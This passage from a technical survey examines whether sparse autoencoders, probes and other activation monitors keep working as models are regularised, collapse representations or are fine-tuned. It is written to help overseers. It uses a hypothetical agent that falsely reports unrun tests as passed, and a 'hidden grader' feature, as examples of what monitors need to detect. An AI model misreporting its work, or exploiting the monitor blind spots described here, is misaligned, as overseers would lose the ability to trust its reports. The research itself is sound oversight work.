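If SAEs isolate the features that a model uses, their latents should make good inputs for probes, especially when labels are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the latents that differed most between the two classes, usually 16 or 128, and fitted a logistic probe to them. They then tested whether adding these SAE probes to five standard methods that use raw activations improved performance, using validation data to choose between methods.

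With plenty of balanced data, validation selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 datasets, and average test performance fell slightly. SAE probes also brought no consistent gain with few examples, unbalanced classes or wrong labels, and they generalised less well to test texts that differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (AUROC 0.99) but scored only 0.64 on French translations, where it did not fire on the French phrase at all.

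This seems to conflict with the GPT-4o monitoring study, where probes on latents outperformed probes on raw activations. The choice of baseline may account for part of the difference. When Kantamneni and colleagues let the SAE probe use every token instead of only the last, it outperformed the baseline on 19.6% of datasets, up from 2.2%. That fell to 8.7% once they also gave the raw-activation probe a good way to use every token.

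Korznikov and colleagues examined whether standard tests distinguish a trained SAE from a largely random one. They trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B in which every latent's direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These SAEs scored 0.87 on how well descriptions of the latents predicted their activity, compared with 0.90 for ordinary SAEs. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on probing with a single latent, and 0.73 against 0.72 on editing facts through the latents.

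That baseline leaves a lot of room for learning, because a direction with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting point can also have a cosine of 0.6 to any perpendicular direction that training pushes it towards. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02. Completely frozen directions did worse on some tests, explaining 58% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85% for a fully trained SAE, and scoring about 0.6 on editing. But they equalled the trained SAE on single-latent probing at one sparsity level, probably because some of 73,728 random latents will match almost any concept by chance. Korznikov and colleagues present the result as a criticism of the tests rather than a verdict on SAEs.

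Other quality scores have similar problems. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) found in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that the standard scores for vision SAEs did not correlate with one another or with a measure of interpretability that they had checked in a user study. A good score on any of them is therefore poor evidence that a dictionary is complete.

SAEs are still useful for discovery. One latent that Kantamneni and colleagues examined fired on ungrammatical sentences, and many of its apparent mistakes were wrong labels in a widely used dataset. Another fired on punctuation and led them to a flaw in a dataset of human and AI text, where the AI samples tended to end in a full stop and the human ones in a space. Ordinary probes could also find both problems, but the SAE came with descriptions of its latents and could separate several features at once, whereas a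 single probe gives one direction. Despite the failures above, a latent that fires in the right places, and whose removal changes the model's output in the expected way, is still good evidence that the model has the feature.

### What a missing latent shows

Suppose an SAE trained on the original model has a latent for "a hidden grader will score this", and an SAE trained on a more strongly regularised version does not. Before attributing the difference to regularisation, a researcher should train several SAEs with different seeds on the original model. If some of those also lack the latent, its absence from the regularised model's SAE is weak evidence that regularisation removed the feature.

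Using one SAE for both models avoids the seed problem, but its directions and thresholds were fitted to the original model. A latent may therefore stop activating in the changed model only because the feature's direction has shifted or its activation has weakened. Studies of fine-tuned, pruned and quantised models all have to choose between using one SAE for both models and training a separate one for each.

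Probes can narrow down the explanation. If a new probe can detect the property in the regularised model's raw activations, the model still has the feature. The researcher can then fit one probe to the SAE's reconstruction **x̂** and another to the remainder, **x** − **x̂**. If the probe on the reconstruction succeeds, the dictionary holds the information in other latents, as in absorption or tiling. If only the probe on the remainder succeeds, the SAE has left the feature out.

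A missing latent alone shows only that no single latent in this dictionary, at this sparsity, tracks the feature. An alarm that reads single latents will therefore miss the feature even if the model still has it, though a probe on the raw activations may still work. If every probe fails too, the missing latent is only weak additional evidence that the feature was removed, because faint or rare features are hard to detect with either tool.

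## Does representation collapse erase distinctions within a class?

Neural collapse is the best-documented case in which training itself shrinks features that the task does not need. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained 480 image classifiers on seven datasets with equally common classes. They kept training long after the networks had stopped making mistakes on the training images, for 300 to 350 passes through the data. In this late phase, four things happened in the last layer before the classifier:

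1. The representations of each class's training images converged to their average, the class mean.
2. The class means moved to equal distances from their common centre, with the same angle between every pair, as wide as possible.
3. The classifier's weight vector for each class lined up with that class's mean.
4. The network came to choose whichever class had the nearest mean.

With C classes, the cosine between any two class means approaches −1/(C − 1), which corresponds to an angle of 120 degrees for three classes and about 96 degrees for ten. Researchers usually measure collapse within classes by dividing the variance within classes by the variance between class means, which gives zero at full collapse.

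Papyan and his co-authors list better interpretability among the benefits of collapse, because the nearest-mean rule is simple. But collapse may make it harder for an overseer to learn anything about an image other than its class.

### Why weight decay favours collapse

Suppose a network sorts photographs into dogs and cats, and an overseer also wants an alarm for photographs taken inside people's homes. The last layer represents a dog as (1, 0.5) outdoors and (1, −0.5) indoors, and a cat as (−1, 0.5) outdoors and (−1, −0.5) indoors. The classifier uses only the first number, and the alarm goes off when the second is below −0.25.

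Moving both dogs' representations to their average, (1, 0), leaves the classifier's loss unchanged but reduces each one's squared length from 1.25 to 1. A penalty on length therefore favours this change. Afterwards, no probe can recover where the dog was from this layer. The dog's breed would be lost in the same way if other numbers in the representation encoded it.

The same argument applies to any two images of the same class. Let their representations be **m** + **d** and **m** − **d**. For a fixed classifier, cross-entropy is a convex function of the representation, so its average over the two points is at least its value at **m**. Their average squared length is |**m**|² + |**d**|², compared with |**m**|² if both images were represented by **m**. Any difference **d** within a class therefore adds to the penalty and never lowers the average loss.

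This calculation treats each representation as a free variable with its own penalty, a simplification called the unconstrained features model. Real weight decay penalises the weights, and the same weights have to produce the representations of all the images. Two later proofs come closer to practice. *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (Jacot, Súkeník and colleagues, 2024) covers wide networks that end in at least two linear layers. *Neural Collapse is Globally Optimal in Deep Regularized ResNets and Transformers* (Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli, 2025) proves that, in those architectures, the solutions with the lowest possible loss are approximately collapsed, and more closely so as depth grows. Actual training may not reach that loss.

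In experiments, the amount of collapse depends on how the network is trained. *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse* (Zhao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) compared about 3,900 runs on small image datasets and found that networks trained for a realistic length of time collapsed only with weight decay. Two runs with different momentum reached almost the same training loss but clearly different degrees of collapse, so a developer can't judge the degree of collapse from the training loss.

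They also found that AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient, does not produce full neural collapse. But their proof covers only the arrangement of the class means and classifier weights, so AdamW could still remove most of the variation within classes. In one comparison, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation fell by 97.2% under AdamW and 99.5% under Adam.

Rupa (2026), in *Neural Collapse Dynamics*, found that weight decay set the speed of collapse, and that too little or too much prevented it. With cross-entropy loss alone, the variance ratio stayed above 0.076 for 600 passes, although the network classified every training image correctly from the tenth pass on. The ratio fell below 0.01, Rupa's strict criterion for collapse, only in runs that switched to a squared-error loss.

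### Transfer to new classes

A representation that has lost the differences within its classes should be a poor basis for learning new classes that depend on those differences. Kornblith, Chen and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* by training ResNet-50, a standard image network, on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet with nine different objectives. They then froze each network and trained linear probes on its last-layer representations for eight other datasets.

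Class separation is one minus the ratio of the average distance within classes to the average distance overall, so 1 means complete collapse. The last three columns give accuracy in per cent.

| Training objective | Class separation | ImageNet | Car models | Pet breeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.349 | 77.0 | 60.3 | 92.0 |
| With dropout | 0.461 | 77.5 | 54.7 | 92.6 |
| With extra L2 penalty on the final layer | 0.572 | 77.7 | 50.3 | 92.4 |
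| Squared error | 0.845 | 77.2 | 15.3 | 84.7 |

The extra L2 penalty slightly improved ImageNet accuracy but lowered accuracy on car models by ten percentage points. Across the objectives, class separation and average transfer accuracy had a rank correlation of −0.93. Pet breeds were the exception, probably because 25 of the 37 breeds in that dataset are ImageNet classes, so the network was trained to tell them apart rather than only to recognise "dog".

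The loss did not show up in ImageNet accuracy. Kornblith and colleagues used another objective, cosine softmax, in which a single setting adjusts class separation. Raising that setting from 0.04 to 0.08 left ImageNet accuracy at 77.6% but cut accuracy at recognising car models from 45.1% to 25.7%.

The last layer may still have contained the distinctions that the probes missed. The probes had an L2 penalty, which can keep a probe from detecting weakened features, although Kornblith and colleagues tuned the penalty's strength on held-out data.

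The rest of the network was much less affected, and the objectives produced similar representations in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers. When Kornblith and colleagues retrained the whole network on each new dataset instead of freezing it, the extra L2 penalty no longer reduced accuracy. On car models, accuracy was 91.5% with the penalty and 91.3% without it.

*The Tunnel Effect* (2023) found a similar division by probing each layer of networks trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes. Probes for ten classes the networks had not been trained on became less accurate in the later layers, as the representations came to vary in fewer directions. When networks were trained on more classes, the drop began at a later layer. *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024) suggests that neural collapse in these intermediate layers is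 the likely cause. If so, moving the indoor-photograph alarm to an earlier layer may be enough to make it work again.

Collapse helps monitors that detect unfamiliar inputs. Harun, Gallardo and Kanan (2025), in *Controlling Neural Collapse Enhances Out-of-Distribution Detection and Transfer Learning*, compared the layers of one image network. More collapsed layers were worse for learning new classes (a correlation of −0.60) but better for detecting images unlike the training data (0.77). Tight clusters leave empty space between the classes, where unfamiliar images stand out. Harun and colleagues therefore trained networks with a regulariser that pushed nearby representations apart in the earlier layers and a fixed set of weights that encouraged collapse near the output.

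### What remains inside a collapsed class

A network can meet Rupa's strict criterion and still keep the information an overseer wants, though in weaker form. In the dog-and-cat example, the class means are at +1 and −1, so a variance ratio of 0.01 leaves the background number at ±0.1. The old alarm, set at −0.25, never goes off, but a refitted probe could still identify the background every time.

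Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, found this in trained networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane or dog", and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels alone until the usual measures indicated collapse. They then split each of the five clusters in two with an unsupervised method and trained a linear classifier on the resulting ten groups. The classifier identified the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy on new images, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The subclusters were still visible after 1,000 passes through the data.

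Airplanes and dogs are easier to tell apart than breeds of dog, though. When Yang and colleagues used natural groups from a larger dataset, bicycles overlapped with motorcycles and crabs with lobsters, but bicycles and motorcycles both stayed separate from buses and trains. This suggests that similar breeds are more likely to be blurred together than very different subclasses, although the evidence comes from two-dimensional plots, which can hide differences that a trained probe would find. The experiments did not test properties such as background, which vary within every class.

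The architecture also mattered. Yang and colleagues saw the hidden structure in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, another common design. An overseer can't tell from a collapse score which differences remain, so they have to probe the particular network.

### Language models do not collapse in the same way

A language model is also a classifier, with every token in its vocabulary as a class, but it breaks the usual conditions for neural collapse. Wu and Papyan (2024), in *Linguistic Collapse*, list four: there are few enough classes for the symmetric arrangement to fit, the classes are equally common, similar inputs share a label, and training continues past zero error. In the children's stories they used, a comma follows "Once upon a time" only about three-quarters of the time, so the same context can have different labels. The model gives identical contexts the same representation,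 which can't equal two class means at once. The theorem of Súkeník and colleagues assumes such cases don't occur.

Wu and Papyan trained 230 small language models with up to 205 million parameters. Measures of collapse moved in the expected direction with model size, training and regularisation, but collapse was never complete.

*Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) argues that the remaining variation is something the models need to store context, not unfinished collapse that larger models might complete. Part of Wu and Papyan's trend may also come from their measure, which divides variance by the fourth power of a distance and so depends on the scale of the representations. Abrahao used a similar measure in an earlier version of the work, and traced an apparent 145-fold improvement with model size largely to that dependence.

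Abrahao's new measurement uses shares of the total variance, which don't depend on scale. It covers 14 models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each token, Abrahao collected the representations one layer before the last at every position where that token came next, then grouped the tokens into ten broad categories by clustering their means. The total variance splits exactly into three parts:

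Σ n_c σ_c² + Σ n_c |**μ**_c − **m**_k|² + Σ N_k |**m**_k − **μ**|².

Here n_c is the number of times token c occurs, and σ_c² and **μ**_c are the variance and mean of its representations. N_k and **m**_k are the count and mean for category k, which contains c, and **μ** is the overall mean. The first part is variation among contexts that lead to the same token, the second is variation among tokens in the same category, and the third is variation among categories.

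In 13 models, differences among contexts with the same next token accounted for 79–91% of the variance, and differences between broad categories accounted for 4–12%. In GPT-2 XL, the shares were 69% and 28%. Abrahao treats that model as a degenerate case because its category means lie almost along one line. The shares showed no consistent trend with model size and hardly changed when the analysis covered about 25,000 tokens instead of about 500.

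In Pythia-6.9B, the variance within token classes was 7.7 times the variance between them. Rupa's strict criterion for an image classifier is a ratio below 0.01.

The order of events in training also differed. In Pythia, the share of variance between categories rose to 15–21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6%. It later grew by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of the six model sizes with usable data. In the 160-million-parameter model, for instance, it rose from 6.5% to 11.4%. Pythia-1B went against the pattern, and Abrahao does not know why.

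To check this on another model family, Abrahao set four criteria before analysing OLMo-2-1B, and the results met three. The category share peaked early at 20.1%, fell to 8.3%, recovered to 12.4% and then fell slightly to 10.8%. The fourth criterion was not met because a separate measure of collapse changed in the predicted direction but by less than required.

### A floor on the spread

Abrahao also derived a lower limit on how far such representations can collapse. Suppose a category has only two tokens, "passed" and "failed". Given that one of them comes next, the model assigns "passed" a probability q, which depends on the representation **h**. The average of q over contexts is q̄. The information I that context provides about the choice is the average KL divergence between the probabilities in each context (q and 1 − q) and the average probabilities (q̄ and 1 − q̄). If q is the same in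 every context, I is zero.

The model computes q by applying the logistic function to **u**·**h** plus a constant, where **u** is the difference between the two tokens' weight vectors in the final matrix. Suppose **u** has length at most R, and let D be the total variance of **h** within the category. The proof has three steps.

1. The KL divergence is at most (q − q̄)² / (q̄(1 − q̄)). Averaging over contexts gives Var(q) ≥ q̄(1 − q̄)I.
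2. The logistic function has a slope of at most 1/4, so Var(q) ≤ Var(**u**·**h**)/16.
3. The variance along one direction cannot exceed the total, so Var(**u**·**h**) ≤ R²D.

Together they give

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R².

Suppose q is 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half. Then q̄ is 0.5, I is 0.37 nats and, with R = 1, the spread D must be at least 1.47. The spread actually needed is larger, because probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 require values of about +2.2 and −2.2 along **u**, which have a variance of 4.8. Halving R would quadruple the lower bound, so a model with smaller final weights must spread its representations further apart to make the same predictions.

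Abrahao proved the floor only for two-token categories. The version for larger categories is a conjecture, and its constant would probably be tens of thousands of times weaker for a category of 500 tokens. Abrahao therefore tested the proved version on 286 pairs of tokens from four models. The variance along **u** exceeded the floor in every pair, by a median factor of 21, and tended to be larger where context provided more information.

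For whole categories, the spread between the tokens' mean representations also increased with the amount of information that context provided, in all 16 combinations of model and grouping. Total variance within a category was not consistently related to that amount.

### Does the floor protect what overseers need?

The floor protects differences that the model uses to predict the next token. Suppose an agent is about to write "passed" or "failed" in a report on its tests. In some contexts the tests passed, and in others the agent never ran them but is about to claim success. If "passed" has a probability of 0.9 in both cases, the floor allows the two kinds of context to share one representation, as long as it differs from that of contexts where "failed" is likely. At this token, the floor therefore doesn't preserve the distinction between honest and false reports, which is the one an overseer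 most needs.

The floor also depends on the information that the model uses. If stronger regularisation makes the model ignore part of the context, I falls and so does the floor. The inequality means that the model can't remove this variation and keep the same predictions, but under a penalty, removing it can still lower the total loss even though the predictions get worse, as in the weight-decay examples.

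A large total variance also doesn't show that any particular feature has survived. Suppose the feature "nobody ran this test" makes up 0.1% of a layer's variance, all of it within tokens. If training removes the feature from a model whose within-token share is 85%, the share falls only to 84.98%. The high within-token shares in language models rule out collapse to one point per token, but almost any single feature could still have been lost.

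A better reason to expect features of context to survive, at least before the last layer, is that later positions in a transformer can read a token's representations from earlier layers. The token's final representation is used only to predict the next token. A fact that doesn't affect whether the model predicts "passed" or "failed" may still affect the explanation that follows, so keeping it somewhere can help the model predict later tokens. Overseers therefore have reason to probe the middle layers as well as the end of the network, though Abrahao's variance measurements do not test the middle layers.

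Abrahao's models had all been trained to predict text, and none were instruction-tuned. Training a language model to sort inputs into a few fixed labels restores most of the conditions under which image classifiers collapse.

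## Does fine-tuning erase representations or only behaviour?

Fine-tuning continues the training of a pretrained model on a smaller, narrower dataset. If the model then stops showing a behaviour, the representations behind it may be gone, or they may be intact but no longer affect the output. The difference matters for reusing monitors, because a probe built on the original model can work only if the feature it detects is still there.

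### Early evidence from classifiers

Researchers first studied this loss in language models fine-tuned to sort text into a few classes. In *Better Fine-Tuning by Reducing Representational Collapse*, Aghajanyan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2020) defined representational collapse as the degradation of a pretrained model's general-purpose representations during fine-tuning. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, to judge the sentiment of film reviews, then froze it and trained linear classifiers on its representations for six other language tasks. The classifiers did worse after ordinary fine-tuning than after methods that limit how much the model can change. Their own method adds a little random noise to the input and penalises any resulting change in the output.

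Razdaibiedina, Khetan and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Projection Invariance Mitigates Representation Collapse*, ran a similar test on BERT-large, with eight fine-tuning tasks and twelve other tasks for each. The average score on the other tasks was 39.4 after ordinary fine-tuning and 43.2 with a penalty on the squared distance from the pretrained weights. The noise method scored 38.5, so it did not help here. The best results came from a penalty on the representations themselves:

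task loss + λ · min_φ Σ |f_pre(x) − φ(f_fine(x))|².

Here f_pre(x) and f_fine(x) are the representations of input x before and after fine-tuning, and φ is a function that tries to recover the first from the second. If φ has to leave its input unchanged, the penalty keeps each representation close to its original value, so a probe trained before fine-tuning should keep working. If φ can be a small neural network, the model may re-encode information as long as φ can undo the change, so an overseer would have to refit the probe or pass the activations through φ first. The average score was 48.1 in the first case and 47.1 in the second.

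A probe's score can also fall after fine-tuning when the information it tests for is still elsewhere in the network. Mosbach, Khokhlova and colleagues (2020), in *On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge*, fine-tuned RoBERTa on film reviews and probed it for whether two neighbouring words had been swapped. In the upper half of the network, accuracy fell by 7.2 percentage points when the probe read only the first token, but by 4.9 when it read the average over all tokens. In the lower half, the falls were 2.4 and 0.2 points. Some of the information that seemed to be missing was therefore still available at other tokens or in earlier layers.

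### A grammar with deleted rules

Most language models are now fine-tuned to write text. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured separately what such a model writes and what it represents. They needed text whose hidden structure they knew exactly, so they used an artificial grammar called the Random Hierarchy Model.

Each sentence in this grammar starts as one hidden symbol. The symbol expands into a pair of symbols, each of those expands into another pair, and after four rounds there are 16 visible tokens. The grammar has 24 symbols. In the main experiment, each symbol can expand into any of six pairs at each level, and these pairs are synonyms, like "large dog" and "big hound". No pair belongs to two symbols, so a reader who knows the rules can always work back from the tokens to the hidden symbols.

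Luo and colleagues trained a transformer with 12.6 million parameters to predict the next token of such sentences. They then fine-tuned it on sentences that used only three of the six rules for each symbol. The fine-tuning did not explicitly penalise the deleted rules, and it included none of the original data.

Their generation test measured how often the model used a deleted rule when writing sentences. The rate started at about one half.

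For the representation test, they took a sentence, replaced one pair with a deleted synonym, and compared the network's representations of the two versions near the end of the sentence. The two versions mean the same thing, so a network that has learned the grammar represents them almost identically, with a similarity of about 1. They also trained a linear probe to read a hidden symbol from sentences that used kept rules, then tested it on sentences in which a deleted rule expressed that symbol.

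The model soon stopped producing text that used the deleted rules, starting with those at the lowest level of the grammar. The time this took grew roughly as k^(ℓ/2), where k is the number of rules kept per symbol and ℓ is the level. With three kept rules, the top level took about five times as long as the bottom one. Luo and colleagues attribute the slower change at higher levels to a weaker training signal, because high-level choices are less closely linked to any single token. Their derivation strictly covers only the lowest level, and they leave the higher levels as an open problem.

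But the similarity stayed close to 1 for orders of magnitude more steps, then fell at about the same time at the three levels they tested. Between the two changes, the model hardly ever used the deleted rules when writing but still understood them. Given the first half of a sentence written partly with deleted rules, it usually identified the hidden symbol and finished the sentence correctly with kept rules. By analogy, a model that fine-tuning has stopped from writing a certain kind of text may still recognise that text in a user's message, so a monitor that reads the message could still work.

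The probe was fitted without any deleted rules, so its failure in the late stage shows only that deleted rules no longer had the same representation as their synonyms. A probe refitted on deleted rules might still have found the symbol in another form. But the model's predictions after deleted rules got worse at the same time, so the model itself could no longer use the information properly.

### Why the two changes take different times

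Adam, the optimiser in these experiments, rescales each update so that its size is roughly the learning rate η, however large the gradient is. If the data keep pushing a weight in the same direction, the weight moves a distance of about ηt in t steps. If the pushes are random, they partly cancel, and the typical distance is only η√t. Moving a distance D therefore takes

D/η steps under a steady push, and (D/η)² steps under random ones.

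With η = 0.0001 and D = 0.01, that is 100 steps and 10,000 steps.

Luo and colleagues suspected that a steady push removes the behaviour, while random differences between training batches slowly damage the representations. They tested this by fine-tuning at three learning rates, η. The network stopped writing deleted rules after a time proportional to 1/η and lost their representations after a time proportional to 1/η², as the calculation predicts. Late in training, its distance from its pretrained weights also grew roughly as the square root of training time.

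A further experiment ruled out the possibility that the representations decayed because training kept suppressing the deleted rules. Luo and colleagues changed the loss so that it ignored any wrong token once its probability was about 3,000 times lower than that of the model's top prediction. Use of the deleted rules then levelled off at a low rate instead of continuing to fall, but the representations degraded on the same schedule as before.

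The learning rate therefore affects how much fine-tuning damages representations for a given change in behaviour. Halving the learning rate η and doubling the number of steps t leaves the steady movement ηt unchanged, but cuts the random movement η√t by about 29%.

### Weight decay and a pull towards the pretrained weights

Regularisation can make the slow loss faster or prevent it, depending on where it pulls the weights. Luo and colleagues compared two updates, which they applied alongside Adam's own:

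- weight decay: θ ← θ + ηλ(0 − θ)
- pull towards the pretrained weights θ₀: θ ← θ + ηλ(θ₀ − θ)

Acting alone, each would take on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps to bring the weights most of the way to its target. With η = 0.0001 and λ = 0.1, that is 100,000 steps.

Neither weight decay nor the pull towards θ₀ changed how quickly the model stopped writing deleted rules, because that happened long before 1/(ηλ) steps had passed. Weight decay did speed up the loss of the representations. They disappeared after on the order of 1/(ηλ) steps if random drift alone would have taken longer than that, and otherwise only slightly earlier than without decay. The pull towards θ₀ delayed their loss, and a strong enough pull kept the linear probe close to fully accurate throughout the run.

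The result for weight decay fits the earlier threshold formula. The fine-tuning data contain no deleted rules, so the ability to interpret them does not lower the loss, and any positive penalty eventually removes weights that serve only that purpose. The experiment also shows how the timing depends on the learning rate η. The drift time grows as 1/η² and the decay time only as 1/η, so at a low learning rate weight decay is more likely than drift to destroy a representation first.

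A random-walk calculation also suggests why a strong pull can protect representations indefinitely. Suppose each step adds an independent random push of size η to a weight, and the pull moves the weight a fraction ηλ of the way back to θ₀. The variance of its distance from θ₀ settles at about η²/(2ηλ) = η/(2λ). Without the pull, the variance is η²t, which reaches the same value after 1/(2ηλ) steps, or 50,000 in the example above. If the representations can withstand that much drift, they survive however long training lasts.

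Most fine-tuning runs are too short for weight decay to matter in this way. In the film-review experiments of Aghajanyan and colleagues, η was at most 0.000005 and λ was 0.01, so 1/(ηλ) was at least 20 million steps, nearly a thousand times the length of the run. Weight decay is therefore very unlikely to have caused the collapse they measured.

Luo and colleagues' result doesn't show that the KL penalty common in reinforcement learning would protect representations. They studied only supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to predict example texts, and the KL penalty doesn't hold the weights in place.

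### Natural language

The gap between the two changes was much shorter in a model trained on real text. Luo and colleagues trained a 34-million-parameter model on documents in which each sentence was randomly in English or French, then fine-tuned it on English alone. The model stopped writing French well before 100 steps. They also compared its representations of normal French sentences with its representations of the same sentences with the middle words shuffled. If the model represents both in the same way, it has lost much of its ability to make sense of French. The two sets of representations became more alike soon after about 100 steps, or roughly 3 million tokens.

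Retraining on both languages gave a similar result. Models from before this point recovered French almost immediately, but after 1,000 steps of English-only training, recovery took nearly as long as for a model trained only on English from the start. The pattern also appeared with Turkish in place of French, and in models trained without weight decay.

A developer therefore can't assume that a fine-tuned model is still in the safe interval because the interval was long in the grammar. Relearning speed isn't a perfect measure of whether the model is still in that interval either. In the grammar, relearning slowed while the linear probe was still almost fully accurate, because training first had to undo the suppression of the deleted rules.

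There is little evidence from larger models. Luo and colleagues fine-tuned the 0.5- and 1.5-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder on Python files converted to a single style of indentation or string formatting. They report a similar separation between behaviour and representation only "in limited cases". A preference for tabs over spaces is also very different from the features that overseers care about.

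All these experiments removed something from the training data without contradicting it. When Luo and colleagues instead replaced one level of the grammar with new rules, the network had to relearn that level and those above it. They note that their measurements in that case do not show whether the old representations were completely lost.

### Features that pretraining never built

How a model learned something also affects how well it survives later fine-tuning. Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026), in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, analysed a linear network with two layers that goes through pretraining, post-training on a target skill, and further fine-tuning on something else. Suppose a feature passes through weights a and b and should come out at strength s. Gradient descent on the squared error (s − ab)² changes

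a in proportion to b(s − ab), and b in proportion to a(s − ab).

If both weights are zero, training never changes either one. A feature absent after pretraining therefore stays absent during post-training, and the network can learn the new skill only by altering features it shares with other tasks. Later fine-tuning also changes those shared features and so undoes part of the skill. If pretraining included some of the post-training data, the network has a separate feature for the skill, and fine-tuning on data that never activate this feature does not change it.

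Real weights are rarely exactly zero, and in this model a feature that starts slightly above zero grows, though slowly at first. An "absent" feature may therefore be one that is too weak to grow in the time available. The analysis also leaves out weight decay, which would gradually shrink a separate feature while the fine-tuning data do not use it.

Feng and colleagues measured language models' losses, not their representations. They pretrained 135-million-parameter models on web text, with or without some text about music, then post-trained them all on the music text until they stopped improving. The models then predicted the music text about equally well. After fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen more of the music text during pretraining were better at predicting that text. Models with 1 billion parameters showed a similar advantage from early exposure.

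If internal features follow the same pattern, a probe for something a model learned only in post-training is more likely to fail after the next update than a probe for something it learned in pretraining. Testing the probe right after post-training would not reveal this.

### Sparse autoencoders after fine-tuning

Researchers often reuse an SAE trained on the original model, because training a new one for each version takes a lot of compute. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (Chopra, 2026) measured how much an SAE's latents change when the model is fine-tuned. Chopra fine-tuned Gemma 3 1B, which has 26 layers, separately on four tasks, using 2,000 examples for three of them and 50 for the fourth. Chopra calculated the cosine similarity between activations before and after fine-tuning, which is 1 if they point in the same direction. Chopra then passed both sets of activations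 through the original model's SAE and compared the latents in the same way.

| Fine-tuning task | Raw, layer 7 | Latents, layer 7 | Raw, layer 22 | Latents, layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 0.996 | 0.874 | 0.960 | 0.557 |
| School mathematics | 0.996 | 0.894 | 0.968 | 0.708 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 0.998 | 0.898 | 0.980 | 0.707 |
| Calling software tools | 0.999 | 0.949 | 0.976 | 0.873 |

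The raw activations before and after fine-tuning have a cosine of 0.96, so they look almost unchanged, but any one feature could still have changed a lot. For example, suppose an activation has a part of length 5 that is the same for every text, plus one feature at strength 1. If fine-tuning replaces that feature with a different one in a perpendicular direction, the cosine is 25/26, or about 0.96. If the SAE treats the constant part as a fixed offset, the latents before and after have a cosine of 0.

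The latents of this JumpReLU SAE can also exaggerate a change, because a latent outputs 0 when its feature falls just below the threshold. Chopra treats changes in the latents as real changes in the representation because the SAE stayed fixed, but they do not show that any information was lost.

An overseer should therefore not treat a high cosine similarity between raw activations as evidence that an SAE-based monitor still works, or a change in the SAE's latents as evidence that the model has lost features.

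Chopra also concludes that safety training mainly disrupts early layers, because it changed 30 latents at layer 7 and 10 at layer 22. But those counts follow from the method, which collected the ten most affected latents for each unusual direction of change. There were three such directions at layer 7 and one at layer 22. In the table, safety training changed the latents more at layer 22, as did the other tasks.

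Adapting the SAE to the changed model solves only part of the problem. In *Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training*, Gupte, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B for five generations, each on text generated by the previous one, alongside control models trained on the same amount of real text. The original SAE reconstructed these models' activations increasingly poorly compared with those of the controls, especially in Gemma's later layers. Continuing to train the SAE on each new model closed most of that gap.

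In Pythia, however, probes that used only the one, two or five most useful latents still did worse than in the controls. Probes that used all the latents did about as well as before, so the information remained but was spread over more latents. Gemma showed no consistent loss of this kind after the SAE had adapted.

Gupte and colleagues use a linear autoencoder to explain why good reconstruction doesn't guarantee useful latents. Suppose two latents z₁ and z₂ are each +1 or −1, independently and equally often, and z₁ is the property of interest. Rotating the dictionary by 45 degrees gives the new latents (z₁ + z₂)/√2 and (z₁ − z₂)/√2. The reconstruction is identical, and a probe on both latents still recovers z₁ perfectly. But a probe on the first one alone is right only 75% of the time, because that latent is zero whenever z₁ and z₂ differ.

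A monitoring alarm based on a single latent therefore needs new validation after the SAE has adapted, even if reconstruction is as good as before. A probe on all the latents is more likely to keep working. But the experiment was much harsher than ordinary fine-tuning. By the fifth generation, Pythia's perplexity on real text (a measure of how poorly it predicts each token) was more than twice the control's. The results are also measured relative to the control models, so they exclude any damage that continued training on real text does to an SAE.

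Ordinary instruction tuning can change representations much less. *DLM-Scope* (2026) examined Dream-7B, a model that writes by filling in masked tokens over several passes instead of strictly from left to right. It reports that at five of the six layers tested, all but the deepest, an SAE trained on the base model worked almost as well in the instruction-tuned version as one trained on that version. This test measured how the model performed with the SAE's reconstruction in place of its activations, so it doesn't show whether individual latents kept their meaning.

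### Reusing a probe

Direct tests of probes suggest that fine-tuning usually changes a feature's direction without erasing the feature. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) reports that probes trained on the original model lost accuracy after updates, but refitting them to the new activations recovered most of it. Fine-tuning for privacy did the most damage to probes for private information, while safety fine-tuning left probes for refusal and compliance comparatively stable. A monitor can therefore be especially vulnerable to updates that target the property it detects.

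*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) gives a more favourable result for distilled models, which learn from the outputs of a stronger model. It also cites a 2025 finding by Shrivastava and Holtzman that probes trained on base models often work on their instruction-tuned versions.

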